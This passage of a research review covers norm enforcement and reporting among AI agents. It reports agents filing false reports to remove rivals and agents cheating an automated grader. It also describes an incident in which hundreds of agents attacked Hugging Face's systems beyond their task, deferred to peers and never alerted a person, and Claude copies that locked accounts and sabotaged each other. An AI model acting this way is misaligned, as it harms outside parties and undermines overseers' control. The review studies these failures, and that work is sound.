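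Agents that write their own rules seem to avoid peer punishment too. *Internal vs. External* (2026) describes 30 runs in which agents deliberated about rules for their group. Many proposals mentioned a "penalty" or "punishment", but an overseer or the simulation itself would always impose it. None required an agent to give up its own tokens to punish another, although a separate process that evolved rules did produce one that did. Leaving enforcement to an overseer avoids second-order free-riding, because no member has to bear the burden of punishing alone, but the overseer must be able to detect the offence.

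### Metanorms among language models

Warnakulasuriya and colleagues tested metanorms in the diner's dilemma, in which a group splits a restaurant bill equally and each diner is tempted to order the expensive meal. The eight agents all ran on Llama 3 70B and began with strategies taken from Boyd and Richerson.

| Strategy | Orders the cheap meal | Punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-going cooperator | Always | Nobody |
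| Reluctant cooperator | Only after someone has punished it | Nobody |
| Cooperator-punisher | Always | Diners who order the expensive meal |
| Moralist | Always | The same diners, and anyone who fails to punish |

After each of ten rounds, an agent compared its score $\pi_A$ with the score $\pi_B$ of a randomly chosen agent and copied that agent's strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\pi_B-\pi_A)}}.$$

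An agent whose model scored two points higher copied it 88% of the time, and with equal scores the chance was 50%.

The outcome depended on the size of the penalty. When the language model chose the penalties, reluctant cooperators took over in both starting populations. When punishers gave up 1 point to take 3 or 6 from the target, moralists and cooperator-punishers replaced everyone else. There was one run for each of the six combinations of starting population and penalty.

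The experiment can't show whether metanorms were necessary. Once only moralists and cooperator-punishers remain, nobody orders the expensive meal and nobody fails to punish, so the two strategies behave identically and earn the same. Agents then switch between them at random, as happened in two of the runs. The agents punished because their prompts assigned them strategies that required it. They followed those strategies reliably, which is useful to a developer who wants to write enforcement into a prompt, but this isn't evidence that a model would punish without being told to.

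### Punishing on behalf of someone else

Third-party punishment is punishment by someone the wrongdoing did not harm, which removes personal revenge as a motive. Language models punish readily in these experiments.

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,017 people with the same number of agents on each of four models. Each agent received the age, gender and psychological test scores of one of the human participants. In the game, one player divides 30 points with another, either equally or keeping up to 20. An observer with 10 points can then pay between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The other player gets nothing back.

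People punished more as the split became less fair, and less as punishment became more expensive. The models' punishment rate jumped between a split of 15–15 and one of 16–14, then stayed high as splits became less fair. At the highest price, punishing a 16–14 split destroys 25 points in response to a two-point difference. The models were also less sensitive to the price than people were, and GPT-3.5 punished more when it cost more. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, took more account of the price than the other two, though still less than people.

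The researchers also asked participants to rate how pleasant and how intense their feelings were. When splits were unfair, more negative ratings went with more punishment (a correlation of −0.73 for o3-mini and −0.19 for people). Asking for the ratings also increased punishment. The increase was larger in three of the models than in people, and about the same in o3-mini as in people.

Liu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that emotion-like states guide the models' decisions. A simpler explanation is that a model that has just written a strongly negative number tends to stay consistent with it. As a control, the researchers had some people solve arithmetic problems in the same format, which did not make them punish more, but they report no such control for the models. The personas included scores for emotional reactivity and sensitivity to injustice, which may also have encouraged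 a strong response.

*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) repeated an earlier human experiment with GPT-4o. An agent watches a player keep all of $10 instead of sharing it, and can pay $2 to take $6 away from that player. Every agent without a persona punished the player. When the researchers gave the agents different backgrounds and personalities, 64.8% punished if others would learn of their decision and 48.9% if it stayed private.

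Reputation therefore accounts for about a quarter of the public punishment in this simulation. Cross and colleagues attribute the rest to an intrinsic motive to enforce fairness. But GPT-4o punished every time until the personas gave some agents a reason not to, so the private rate may reflect the mix of personas more than any motive in the model. The researchers present both rates as untested predictions about people.

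Being seen to punish did earn observers more trust. In a second stage, another agent could send money to the observer. The amount sent was tripled, and the observer decided how much to return. Agents sent about 50% of their money to observers that had punished and 41% to those that had not. Punishers returned 55% of what they received, compared with 45% for non-punishers. People show the same pattern. If the sender again starts with $10, a punisher receives about $2.70 more than a non-punisher, which is more than the $2 it spent on punishing. But punishers also return more, so they keep about as much as non-punishers and never recover the $2.

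### Why the results conflict

Models punished the wrong players in Teo's game, preferred rewards in the game with a choice of groups, and punished almost any unfairness when they were observers. These results conflict partly because the experiments gave models different tasks and options. An observer sees one obvious offender and chooses whether to punish or accept, while a player in Teo's game has to work out from three contributions who deserves punishment and how much. Only Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also offered rewards, and a model that punishes when punishment is the only response available might choose a reward when it can.

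Model size probably matters for the harder task, since only the largest Qwen model clearly directed punishment at low contributors. A small model may do little more than pair large contributions with large penalties. But the trend was not steady, as the 3-billion-parameter model was neutral and the 14-billion-parameter model was antisocial. All six sizes also belong to one model family. Size can't explain why GPT-4o never punished in the game with a choice of groups but always punished as an observer without a persona.

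Prompts and personas can change a single model's results. Asking for a rating of feelings increased punishment, renaming the sanction changed contributions by several tokens, and adding personas cut GPT-4o's punishment rate from 100% to 65%. Without personas, copies of one model tend to make the same decision, so a group's apparent unanimity can be one answer repeated many times.

Public goods games and third-party punishment experiments are famous, so models trained on papers about them may also reproduce the expected response without weighing the situation. Liu and colleagues asked for numerical ratings partly to reduce reliance on memorised phrases, but their game was still adapted from a classic one. Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because a model that simply repeated the published findings would have punished free-riders in Teo's game and raised contributions. In the game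 with a choice of groups, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retested Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini with a story in place of the standard description, and each model largely kept its pattern of cooperating or defecting.

Researchers could test one model in all these designs with the same wording, varying only whether it has a persona and whether it can reward. If GPT-4o stopped punishing as an observer once it could compensate the victim instead, the available actions would explain much of the conflict between the results.

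### Training agents to punish

A developer can remove second-order free-riding by rewarding the punisher. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, did this with small neural networks that collect berries. Each berry is worth 4 points, but one of the 24 colours is poisonous. Eating a poisonous berry has no effect for 100 steps, after which every berry is worth only 1 point to that agent. Because the delay makes the cause hard to identify, agents without a rule never learned to avoid the poison.

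The researchers then made the poisonous colour taboo. An agent that ate it changed colour in the eyes of the others, who could fire a penalty beam at it. Firing cost 20 points and took 35 from the target. If the target had broken the taboo, the punisher received those 35 points, a profit of 15. If a share $q$ of an agent's hits landed on offenders, its average profit per hit was

$$15q - 20(1-q) = 35q - 20,$$

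which is positive only when $q$ exceeds about 57%. Agents therefore had to learn whom to hit before punishing could pay. They first stopped hitting the innocent, then became better at hitting offenders, and only after that learned to avoid the taboo berry.

In another version, a harmless colour was also taboo. This pointless rule gave the agents more practice at punishing. Later in training, they ate less poison than agents with only the useful rule, and they did not go back to hitting innocent agents, as some of the other groups did. But the group's total earnings were higher only in the middle of training. This was because even a correct punishment reduced the group's total by 20 points, and many punishments now enforced a rule that protected nobody.

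Köster and colleagues built the rules into the game. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let the agents develop their own. Every agent can see who punished whom and in what situation. From these records it trains a classifier, a small network that predicts whether the group would punish the behaviour in front of it. The agent then receives an extra reward:

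$$
\Omega=\begin{cases}
+\alpha & \text{if it punishes and the classifier predicts punishment}\\
-\beta & \text{if it punishes and the classifier does not}\\
0 & \text{if it does not punish.}
\end{cases}
$$

In most of the experiments $\beta$ was twice $\alpha$, so an agent lost more by punishing against the group's norm than it gained by punishing in line with it. An agent that did not punish lost nothing. The extra reward therefore encourages agents to punish violations, as a metanorm would, without anyone having to punish bystanders.

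In one game, berries of three colours grow faster the more one colour dominates, so the agents do best if they agree on a colour and share the planting. Half of them prefer red and half prefer green. Groups of agents given the extra reward were more likely to settle on one colour and earned more, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. They did not punish less than agents without it, so the gain came from punishing different behaviour.

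Some groups settled on planting blue, which no agent preferred. If agents happened to plant blue early on and punished those who didn't, the classifiers learned that pattern and the reward strengthened it. This is an example of Boyd and Richerson's "anything else", because rewarding agents for enforcing their group's norm makes the norm stable whether or not it is good.

In a second game, about cleaning up pollution, groups whose classifiers kept learning throughout training improved quickly and then declined. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest two reasons. Once free-riding becomes rare, most of the remaining punishment may be random hits on cooperators, so the classifiers learn that cooperators deserve punishment. Or the classifiers may forget how the group treats an offence that no longer occurs. Freezing the classifiers partway through training prevented the decline, but a frozen classifier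 can't adapt if the norm later needs to change. Agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves did better than ordinary agents, but not as well as those with the public record.

Both experiments rewarded punishment and gave no separate reward for helping. Hughes and colleagues came closer to combining the two with a guilt penalty that encouraged helping and an envy penalty that encouraged punishing, though in different games. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* includes both agents that reward and agents that punish in one population, but as fixed strategies in a mathematical model.

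A developer who rewarded both helping and punishing would have to decide how much each is worth. In Köster and colleagues' game, one correct hit earns almost as much as four berries. At that rate, an agent would abandon any helpful act worth less than 15 points to chase an offender. It would also earn more in a group where offences continued than in one where they had stopped.

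## Reporting systems and how dishonest agents abuse them

An agent can report a wrongdoer to a platform without the sacrifice that punishing it directly would require, because the platform imposes the penalty. This also makes lying easy, since an agent can remove a competitor at no loss to itself by reporting it when it has broken no norm. In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Ye and Steinhardt measured the damage from such false reports and compared five ways of handling them.

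### Three environments and two kinds of bad agent

Ye and Steinhardt ran two other environments besides their social network of competing advertisers. All three ran for up to 15 rounds, and half the agents in each were bad. On the social network, 64 simulated users each vote for one post or none. In one of the other two, a chatbot environment, random pairs of agents answer the same request, and the agent that wins over more of five simulated users gets a point.

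In the fishery, each agent can take up to 100 fish a round from a lake that holds 3,000. The stock regrows fastest, by 225 fish a round, when it is at half its maximum, so 20 agents could each take about 11 fish a round indefinitely. If all 20 took 100, the lake would hold 1,200 fish after one round and none after two.

The prompts set out rules adapted from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for fisheries. They also tell agents that everyone is responsible for reporting violations, and that a report may get its target banned.

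The researchers made bad agents in two ways. They fine-tuned some on examples of bad advice and insecure computer code, unrelated to reporting or competition, and prompted others to win at all costs. In one harsher version of the prompt, they hinted at using the rules to eliminate rivals, and in another they explicitly told the agent to do so with false reports.

### When every report removes its target

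Under the simplest rule, called Naive, one report removes the accused agent. Ye and Steinhardt judge a rule by the share of rule-breaking agents it has removed (the true removal rate) and the share of rule-abiding agents it has removed (the false removal rate). They plot the true rate against the false rate over the simulation and divide the area under the curve by the area that random removal would produce, so a score of 1 is no better than chance. If the two rates rise in a fixed proportion, the score is their ratio, so a rule with a score of 3 would have removed 30% of rule-breaking agents by the time it had removed 10% of rule-abiding ones.

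With fine-tuned bad agents, Naive scored 1.33 on the social network and 1.10 among the chatbots, so it removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. The bad agents filed mostly false reports there, and some openly gave their reasons, including one that reported a rival because it is "always good to eliminate competition". Nobody had trained or told these agents to abuse the reporting system. The same thing happened with a different model, GPT-OSS-120B.

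In the fishery, the fine-tuned agents' reports were mostly accurate, and Naive scored 3.14. This is probably because the worst offender there is also the agent that others gain most by removing. Everyone can see how many fish each agent took, and an agent that wants more fish benefits most from removing whoever takes the most. On the social network, an agent benefits most from removing a rival with a similar product or a popular post, whether or not that rival has broken a rule. The fishery's advantage disappeared with the agents prompted to win, for which Naive scored 0.81, worse than chance.

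The chatbot result needs some caution. Agents there rarely thought of reporting anyone, so the researchers added a reminder to consider how to improve their leaderboard standing and whether their last opponent had broken a rule. Good and bad agents both received it, but mentioning the two together may have suggested reporting opponents as a way to climb the leaderboard. The social network's prompt had no such reminder, and the bad agents there still filed false reports.

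### Five ways to handle a report

The other four mechanisms use a very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, as a judge. It reads the rules, the accused agent's visible actions over the last three rounds and the reporter's stated reason, then gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Only a score of 1 counts as a confirmed violation.

**Checked** sends every report to the judge and removes the accused agent if the judge confirms the violation. If the judge does not confirm a false report, the liar loses nothing and can file another in the next round.

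**Backfire** also removes the reporter if the judge rejects the report. This stops persistent liars quickly, but it removes honest agents too when they make a mistake or the judge does. If the judge wrongly rejected one accurate report in ten, an honest agent that filed 15 accurate reports would have a 21% chance of surviving them all.

**RepVote** keeps a reliability score for each reporter. If the judge has confirmed $v_i$ of agent $i$'s reports and rejected $f_i$, the score is

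$$\rho_i=\frac{2+v_i}{3+v_i+f_i}.$$

Every agent therefore starts with a score of 2/3, as if it had already filed two accurate reports and one false one. When it accuses another agent, its score is added to the accused agent's suspicion total. The judge examines the case only when that total reaches 2/3, so a new agent can trigger a review with a single report, while a known liar can't do so alone. After the verdict, the scores of all the agents that contributed to the total go up or down, and the total returns to zero.

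**EscRepVote** makes each false report count for more than the last. The first counts as three, the second as six, the third as nine, and so on:

$$\rho_i=\frac{2+v_i}{3+v_i+3\,(1+2+\dots+f_i)}.$$

Under RepVote and EscRepVote, a false report only reduces the weight of the agent's later reports and never gets the agent removed. The advertising rules do not forbid false reports, so an agent that lied only in its reports could stay on the social network until the end.

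### One mistake and repeated lies

Suppose an honest agent files one mistaken report, a dishonest agent files three false ones, and neither has filed any accurate reports. The table gives each agent's score and the number of accurate reports it would need to get back to 2/3.

| False reports | RepVote score | Accurate reports to recover | EscRepVote score | Accurate reports to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
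| 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.10 | 36 |

Under EscRepVote, the honest agent can still get a case examined if it reports the same target again in the next round, since two reports at 0.33 add up to 2/3. The dishonest agent would have to report one target seven times.

Escalation matters most against an agent that mixes lies with accurate reports to protect its score. Under RepVote, an agent can lie in up to a third of its reports indefinitely and still trigger the judge without other agents' reports, so 100 of its 300 reports could be false. The limit would be 42 if every false report counted as three without escalating, and it is nine under EscRepVote.

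The same arithmetic eventually silences honest agents too. An agent that is wrong once in every 20 reports falls below 2/3 after about 107 reports and keeps falling, because its penalties grow faster than its accurate reports can offset them. Fifteen rounds are probably too few to show this. Letting old mistakes expire would help honest agents, but it would also let a patient liar start again.

These penalties probably do little to deter lying in the simulations; EscRepVote works by ignoring liars instead. Agents see who has been banned, but they get no direct feedback on whether the judge accepted their reports, and the reporting instructions do not mention reliability scores. No one has tested whether agents would lie less if they knew about the scores.

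### How well the mechanisms worked

The table gives each mechanism's score, averaged over eight runs.

| Environment | Bad agents | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social network | Fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| | Told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| | Given a hint to abuse | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| | Told to abuse | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
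| Chatbots | Fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| | Told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| | Given a hint to abuse | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| | Told to abuse | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery | Fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| | Told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| | Given a hint to abuse | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
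| | Told to abuse | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and never scored below 1.77. Backfire came first in five settings and EscRepVote in four, but in all five of Backfire's wins the bad agents had been given a hint or an instruction to abuse reports. The more such agents lie, the faster Backfire removes them. Against fine-tuned agents in the chatbot environment, Backfire did worse than chance.

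The difference in false removals was clearest on the social network with agents told to win. By the last round, EscRepVote and Backfire had removed about the same share of rule-breakers, but EscRepVote had removed only about half as many innocent agents. Checked, which keeps no reliability scores, did slightly better than EscRepVote there (3.38 against 3.25). The reason to use reliability scores is therefore that they work consistently when a platform doesn't know what kind of liar it will face.

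Ye and Steinhardt also present reliability scores as a way to reduce the time the judge spends. EscRepVote used less of the judge's time than Checked in eight of the 12 settings, but 71% more in one of the others. On average across all 12, it used about 1% less.

Small differences in the table mean little. When the researchers repeated some settings with four runs instead of eight, EscRepVote's score rose from 2.76 to 3.40 with fine-tuned agents on the social network and fell from 3.93 to 3.13 with chatbots told to win.

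### Who decides what counts as a violation

The removal rates depend on a language model's assessment of which agents broke a rule. GPT-5-mini made this assessment after each simulation. It had access to the agents' private reasoning, so it could classify an agent as a rule-breaker for a plan that the small judge could not see.

Ye and Steinhardt compared GPT-5-mini's verdicts with those of a stronger model, GPT-5.4. The two agreed on 81% to 89% of agents, but GPT-5.4 found violations by 13% of the agents that GPT-5-mini had cleared on the social network, 28% among the chatbots and 37% in the fishery. Some of the removals counted as false were therefore deserved by GPT-5.4's standard.

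Agents may also disagree in good faith about borderline cases. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues designed a mechanism for communities such as Wikipedia, where violations have no precise definition. It treats a violation as anything most members would object to, and rewards members for monitoring one another. It draws partly on peer prediction, which scores a report by how well it fits other members' reports. This removes the need for a single judge, but it would be poorly suited to populations in which half the members are dishonest, because dishonest agents could coordinate their answers.

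A wrong verdict can cause harm beyond the case it decides. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) found that an honest agent's warning reduced cheating in teams of coding agents, but most agents still cheated once an automated check had accepted the cheat.

False accusations can also do damage when they don't lead to a removal. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested agents that had done a task correctly and were then told they had got it wrong. The agents damaged their correct work in up to 60% of runs. Weaker models tended to confess and then "fix" the work, while stronger ones often damaged it after finding evidence that it was right. A platform that passes every accusation on to the accused could therefore cause harm even if its judge rejected all the false ones.

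### New identities and colluding accusers

In Ye and Steinhardt's populations, nobody joins and no removed agent returns. On an open platform, a liar could open a new account. Under EscRepVote, an agent with one false report has a score of 0.33, while a newcomer has 0.67, so the liar gains by starting again. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) calls this whitewashing and describes the usual remedy of distrusting newcomers until they have proved themselves. However, honest newcomers' first reports would then also count for little.

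One operator can also run many accounts, which researchers call a Sybil attack. Each new account can trigger the judge once by itself. If the judge wrongly upheld 5% of false reports, 15 accounts taking turns to accuse the same innocent agent would have a 54% chance of removing it. Reliability scores give little protection because each account needs to lie only once.

Many platforms may be open to this kind of attack. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites security researchers who traced Moltbook's more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. This does not prove manipulation, since one person may have good reasons to run many agents. The evidence is stronger for ERC-8004, a system that records ratings of AI agents on blockchains. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found signs that coordinated groups of reviewers were mass-producing ratings there. When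 the researchers removed the suspect ratings, many agents had no valid rating left.

Separate agents can also agree to accuse the same target. Some of Ye and Steinhardt's bad agents tried this on the social network by asking others in private messages to report a third agent. The study records these messages but does not measure organised groups' ability to defeat the mechanisms. Its mathematical analysis of reliability scores covers one agent at a time and assumes that the agent lies at a steady rate.

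### Getting honest agents to report

Even a perfect judge can only examine the reports that agents file. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, placed ten agents running on Grok in a simulated town where they could intimidate, rob or punch each other and set fire to buildings. When agents could report crimes only at the police station, they reported 16% of crimes in one version and 4% in another. When they could report from anywhere, they reported about a third in both. A signed record of every action proved 92% of the reports they filed, compared with 42% when proof depended on witnesses.

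Punishment did not reform the main offender, an agent called Anchor with instructions to stir up conflict. Anchor committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Offenders also attacked the agents that had reported them.

Even an agent that weighed gains against penalties had little reason to stop committing crimes. An act of intimidation earned 80 points of influence, and a proven report took away 210. If every report were proven, intimidation would lose an agent influence on average only when more than 38% of acts were reported. Ye and Steinhardt's simulations instead removed convicted agents, which prevents repeat offences but makes every wrongful conviction permanent.

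Training can make silence worse. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game*, studied agents that share a reward for completed tasks, so an agent that reports an unsafe task and stops it lowers everyone's reward, including its own. An auditor checks agents at random and fines those that stayed silent. Suppose a task is worth 1 point to the team and has four witnesses, any of which can stop it. If each stays silent with probability $p$ and the expected fines for complete silence add up to 1.5, the team's expected reward is

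$$J(p)=p^4-1.5\,p.$$

The team scores higher if everyone reports (0) than if everyone stays silent (−0.5), but small changes will not move a team that has learned silence towards reporting. If each witness becomes 1% likely to report, the chance that the task is completed falls by almost 4%, which loses the team about 0.04 points, while the expected fines fall by only 0.015. Training therefore pushes the agents back towards silence whenever $p$ is above about 0.72. For the first small increase in reporting to raise the team's score, the expected fines would have to exceed 4 points, whereas fines above 1 point are enough to make universal reporting better than universal silence.

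Casheekar and Tangirala tested this prediction on small neural networks that had already learned to stay silent. They counted a run as a success only if agents stopped more than 99% of unsafe tasks and still completed at least 90% of legitimate ones, since a team could avoid every fine by reporting everything. When all the agents shared one network and acted independently, none of 48 runs succeeded. When the witnesses of each task used separate networks, nine of 48 succeeded. When all the agents acted on a shared random choice, so that they reported or stayed silent together, all 48 succeeded.

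Another option is to reward agents for reporting. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* suggests a "bounty pool" for agents that flag suspicious conduct, and argues that imperfect reports are still useful because they can trigger audits. A bounty paid before an audit would also reward false reports, so payment should depend on what the audit finds.

Reports also need someone to act on them. In a DeepMind experiment, 24% of the agents working on mathematical problems blew the whistle on cheating, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). But nobody was monitoring the complaint channel, as Casheekar and Tangirala note, and the fraud continued.

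### When the enforcer is dishonest

Ye and Steinhardt's judge makes mistakes, but it has nothing to gain from its verdicts. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested what happens when the enforcer takes sides. They divided the town's agents among three organisations and let one of them run the platform. In the dishonest version, a script let that organisation's agents commit crimes, deleted the evidence and filed false reports against the other organisations' agents. The platform upheld all 55 false reports and none of the 42 complaints that agents filed.

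The victims kept filing complaints although none had succeeded, with 3 on the first day and 24 on the second, and nobody proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation. When each organisation held its own copy of the signed record and checked the others' claims, the same script produced no false convictions. The researchers did not test two organisations cheating together. They also designed the record system themselves, though they registered their predictions in advance and published every run.

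Enforcers can also be bribed. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) ran 4,320 five-player public goods games in which a leader could fine the other players. Players could offer the leader private payments. Leaders running on GPT-5.6 Luna imposed smaller fines on free-riders that offered bribes, even when instructed to put the group's earnings first. In groups running on Claude Haiku 5.5, players rarely offered bribes, but leaders set fines so badly that they wiped out much of the benefit of cooperation.

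Publishing each player's contributions, bribes and fines did not reliably help. When one player always held back contributions and offered the leader a minimal bribe, publication significantly reduced the group's earnings. One possible reason is that the other players could see that free-riding went unpunished but had no power to replace the leader.

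## Whether agents step in to stop destructive acts

Most experiments on reporting make clear to agents that they can report wrongdoing and to whom. The roughly 700 OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 seem to have had no such guidance, but each could still have refused, objected on the agents' message board or tried to reach a person. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that were already using the message board when the attack began to spread. More than 90% of these agents soon joined it, some only briefly.

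### How agents responded to the attack

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their hacking test by cheating. They wrongly believed that a grader would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, so they kept looking for a way to satisfy it. Most hoped that Hugging Face's systems would hold clues to how the grader worked.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning as they joined during the peak hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

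| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or reaching it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' past work | 89 |
| Gaining access or resources that agents could share | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the program that the task depended on | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group or returning favours | 21 |

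The system assigned each agent one main reason for joining the attack. For about 60 agents it was to understand the grader, and for about 30 it was to get solutions or other agents' work. Wijk and colleagues describe a general inclination to help peers, but by this count that was seldom the main reason.

Few agents objected to the attack on Hugging Face. One refused to take part after concluding that another agent's activity was malicious. Another continued but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that some agents quit, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". These refusals did not slow the other agents.

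One objection did lead another agent to drop its plan. That agent had gained the use of someone else's email account and was considering writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the board for consent or a veto, and a second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get into a system.

Wijk and colleagues think the agent that objected probably took part in the attack. The agent that obeyed recorded the objector's name as 38148C, which is also the name of the agent whose discoveries had started the attack. If they are the same agent, it had opened the way into a company's systems but objected to misleading one of the company's users.

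The veto worked because the first agent asked before acting and then waited. In another case, an agent announced a riskier plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and took their silence as consent. Requests to pause also sometimes failed, and OpenAI quotes one agent complaining that another had ignored several such requests.

OpenAI also states that some agents took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. That would be the most direct intervention in the incident, but the message OpenAI quotes as an example shows only an agent declining to take part. Wijk and colleagues' account of the agents' ethical objections doesn't include a case of destructive action to stop a transfer.

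Agents were much more willing to protect each other. When one volunteer tried to make its own system restart and then went silent, others told everyone within about ten minutes not to repeat the test. Agents also warned newcomers not to look at the cheated answer to their own task, because they thought seeing it would ruin their chances. So agents could notice harm and tell others to stop, but they did so for members of the group and hardly ever for Hugging Face.

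No agent tried to alert a person. A search of all the transcripts found ten apparent cases of an agent considering it, but only three to six were genuine. One agent decided that reporting was not its task. Others saw no way to report, because no user was present in the conversation, and they did not look for one. One agent called for urgent containment after seeing an exposed private key, but it addressed the call to the message board. Anderson's further explanation is that agents mostly found the board while already looking for ways to cheat, so those most likely to report cheating may seldom have reached it.

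These counts are uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, classified the transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They had no time to check the table of motives closely, and their search for signs that agents knew they were out of bounds covered only 10 to 30 transcripts. Agents' written reasoning may also leave out what drove their decisions. The finding that no agent raised the alarm is more certain, because OpenAI traces its discovery of the attack to a security alert on 19 July and mentions no warning from an agent.

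### Why agents gave up their own runs

The agents' willingness to sacrifice their own runs is harder to explain than the attack, which was at least an attempt to pass the test. A coordinating agent appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little time left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably end their chances. One recruit agreed, then tried to delay. Another agent told the recruit that it had no score left to lose and that the result would save hundreds. The recruit wrote that its "gut" was against going ahead but that "continuity and fairness says go", and it seems to have run the experiment.

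Many of the agents that volunteered believed they had little to lose, because they had seen the cheated answer to their task and expected to fail whatever they did. In fact, OpenAI's grader checked only the answer, so they could have passed by submitting it, but they did not know this. Their belief matters more than the grader's actual rule in explaining their choice, because an agent that sees no chance of passing needs only a slight reason to help.

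There are three possible explanations for what that reason was. One is that training had rewarded agents for their group's success. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the main model was trained for persistence and for collaboration with other agents. In rare cases, agents also improvised ways to collaborate during training when they should have worked alone, and the training reinforced this. But OpenAI doesn't say in either of its accounts that it scored agents on a group's results. Swapping answers can raise each agent's own score, so the reinforced collaboration would explain why agents shared information but not why they sacrificed themselves.

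A second explanation is obedience. A subagent rewarded in training when the lead agent's whole project succeeds can learn to follow assignments without considering whom they benefit. Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks subagent training contributed a lot to agents deferring to one another. In the incident, one agent reasoned that it "should obey collective" before a sacrifice. Another had decided not to harm outside systems, but carried on after a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, because it treated the message as authorisation.

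The third is peer pressure. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but continued, giving the reason "peers doing it". *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) found, across 22,500 runs, that just telling a model what other agents had concluded could make it abandon an answer it had correctly worked out. The experiment tested accuracy, so it shows that models can go along with others against their own reasoning, but not that they will do wrong or give up a reward to fit in.

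None of the three explanations fits every case. Obedience doesn't explain why some agents set up risky experiments that nobody had assigned, noting that the results would help peers and not themselves. The agent that first proposed one such experiment later cancelled its own version. It was more than 90% confident that it already had an answer that would pass, and it estimated the risk to its task at perhaps 20%. Weighing risk against benefit fits group reward better than obedience, but it also fits an agent that mainly wanted to pass.

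A controlled test would need agents that still have something to lose. Suppose an agent has a probability $p$ of passing its task and can give up its run to raise the chance of each of $n$ peers by $d$. If it has learned to maximise the group's total score, it should volunteer when

$$nd > p.$$

With $p=0.5$ and $d=0.01$, it should refuse when ten peers would benefit, because the expected gain is 0.1 passes, and volunteer when 100 would, because the gain is 1. An obedient agent should volunteer if and only if a coordinator orders it to, regardless of how many peers would benefit. An agent that yields to peer pressure should respond to how many others have already volunteered. Researchers could vary these three factors separately. In the incident they often occurred together, and many of the volunteers estimated that $p$ was close to zero, so almost any motive would have been enough to make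 them volunteer.

OpenAI could also examine how it scored the model during training and compare versions from before and after the multi-agent training. Wijk and colleagues had no way to do either.

Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If group reward produced the sacrifices, OpenAI would need to change how it scores agents. If peer pressure did, it could limit what agents see of one another. OpenAI is building training exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which addresses obedience. But if models applied that distrust to every message from a peer, the first agent would also have ignored the veto of its email, because the objector had no more authority than the agent that posted "GO". A safer rule would require an agent to get a person's authorisation before going beyond its task, but allow it to stop at a peer's request.

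### When agents take each other for attackers

An agent can also do damage while trying to prevent it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment based on behaviour that the company had seen in real use. Three copies of the same Claude model shared a machine, and each had to translate the same Python program into a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic watched each group for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times for each model.

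Each agent's work kept disappearing as the other agents did their own. All the models soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to protect their own work and sabotage everyone else's. Agents locked each other's accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Each agent saw itself as stopping an attack, because it had correctly noticed the damage but misjudged the cause.

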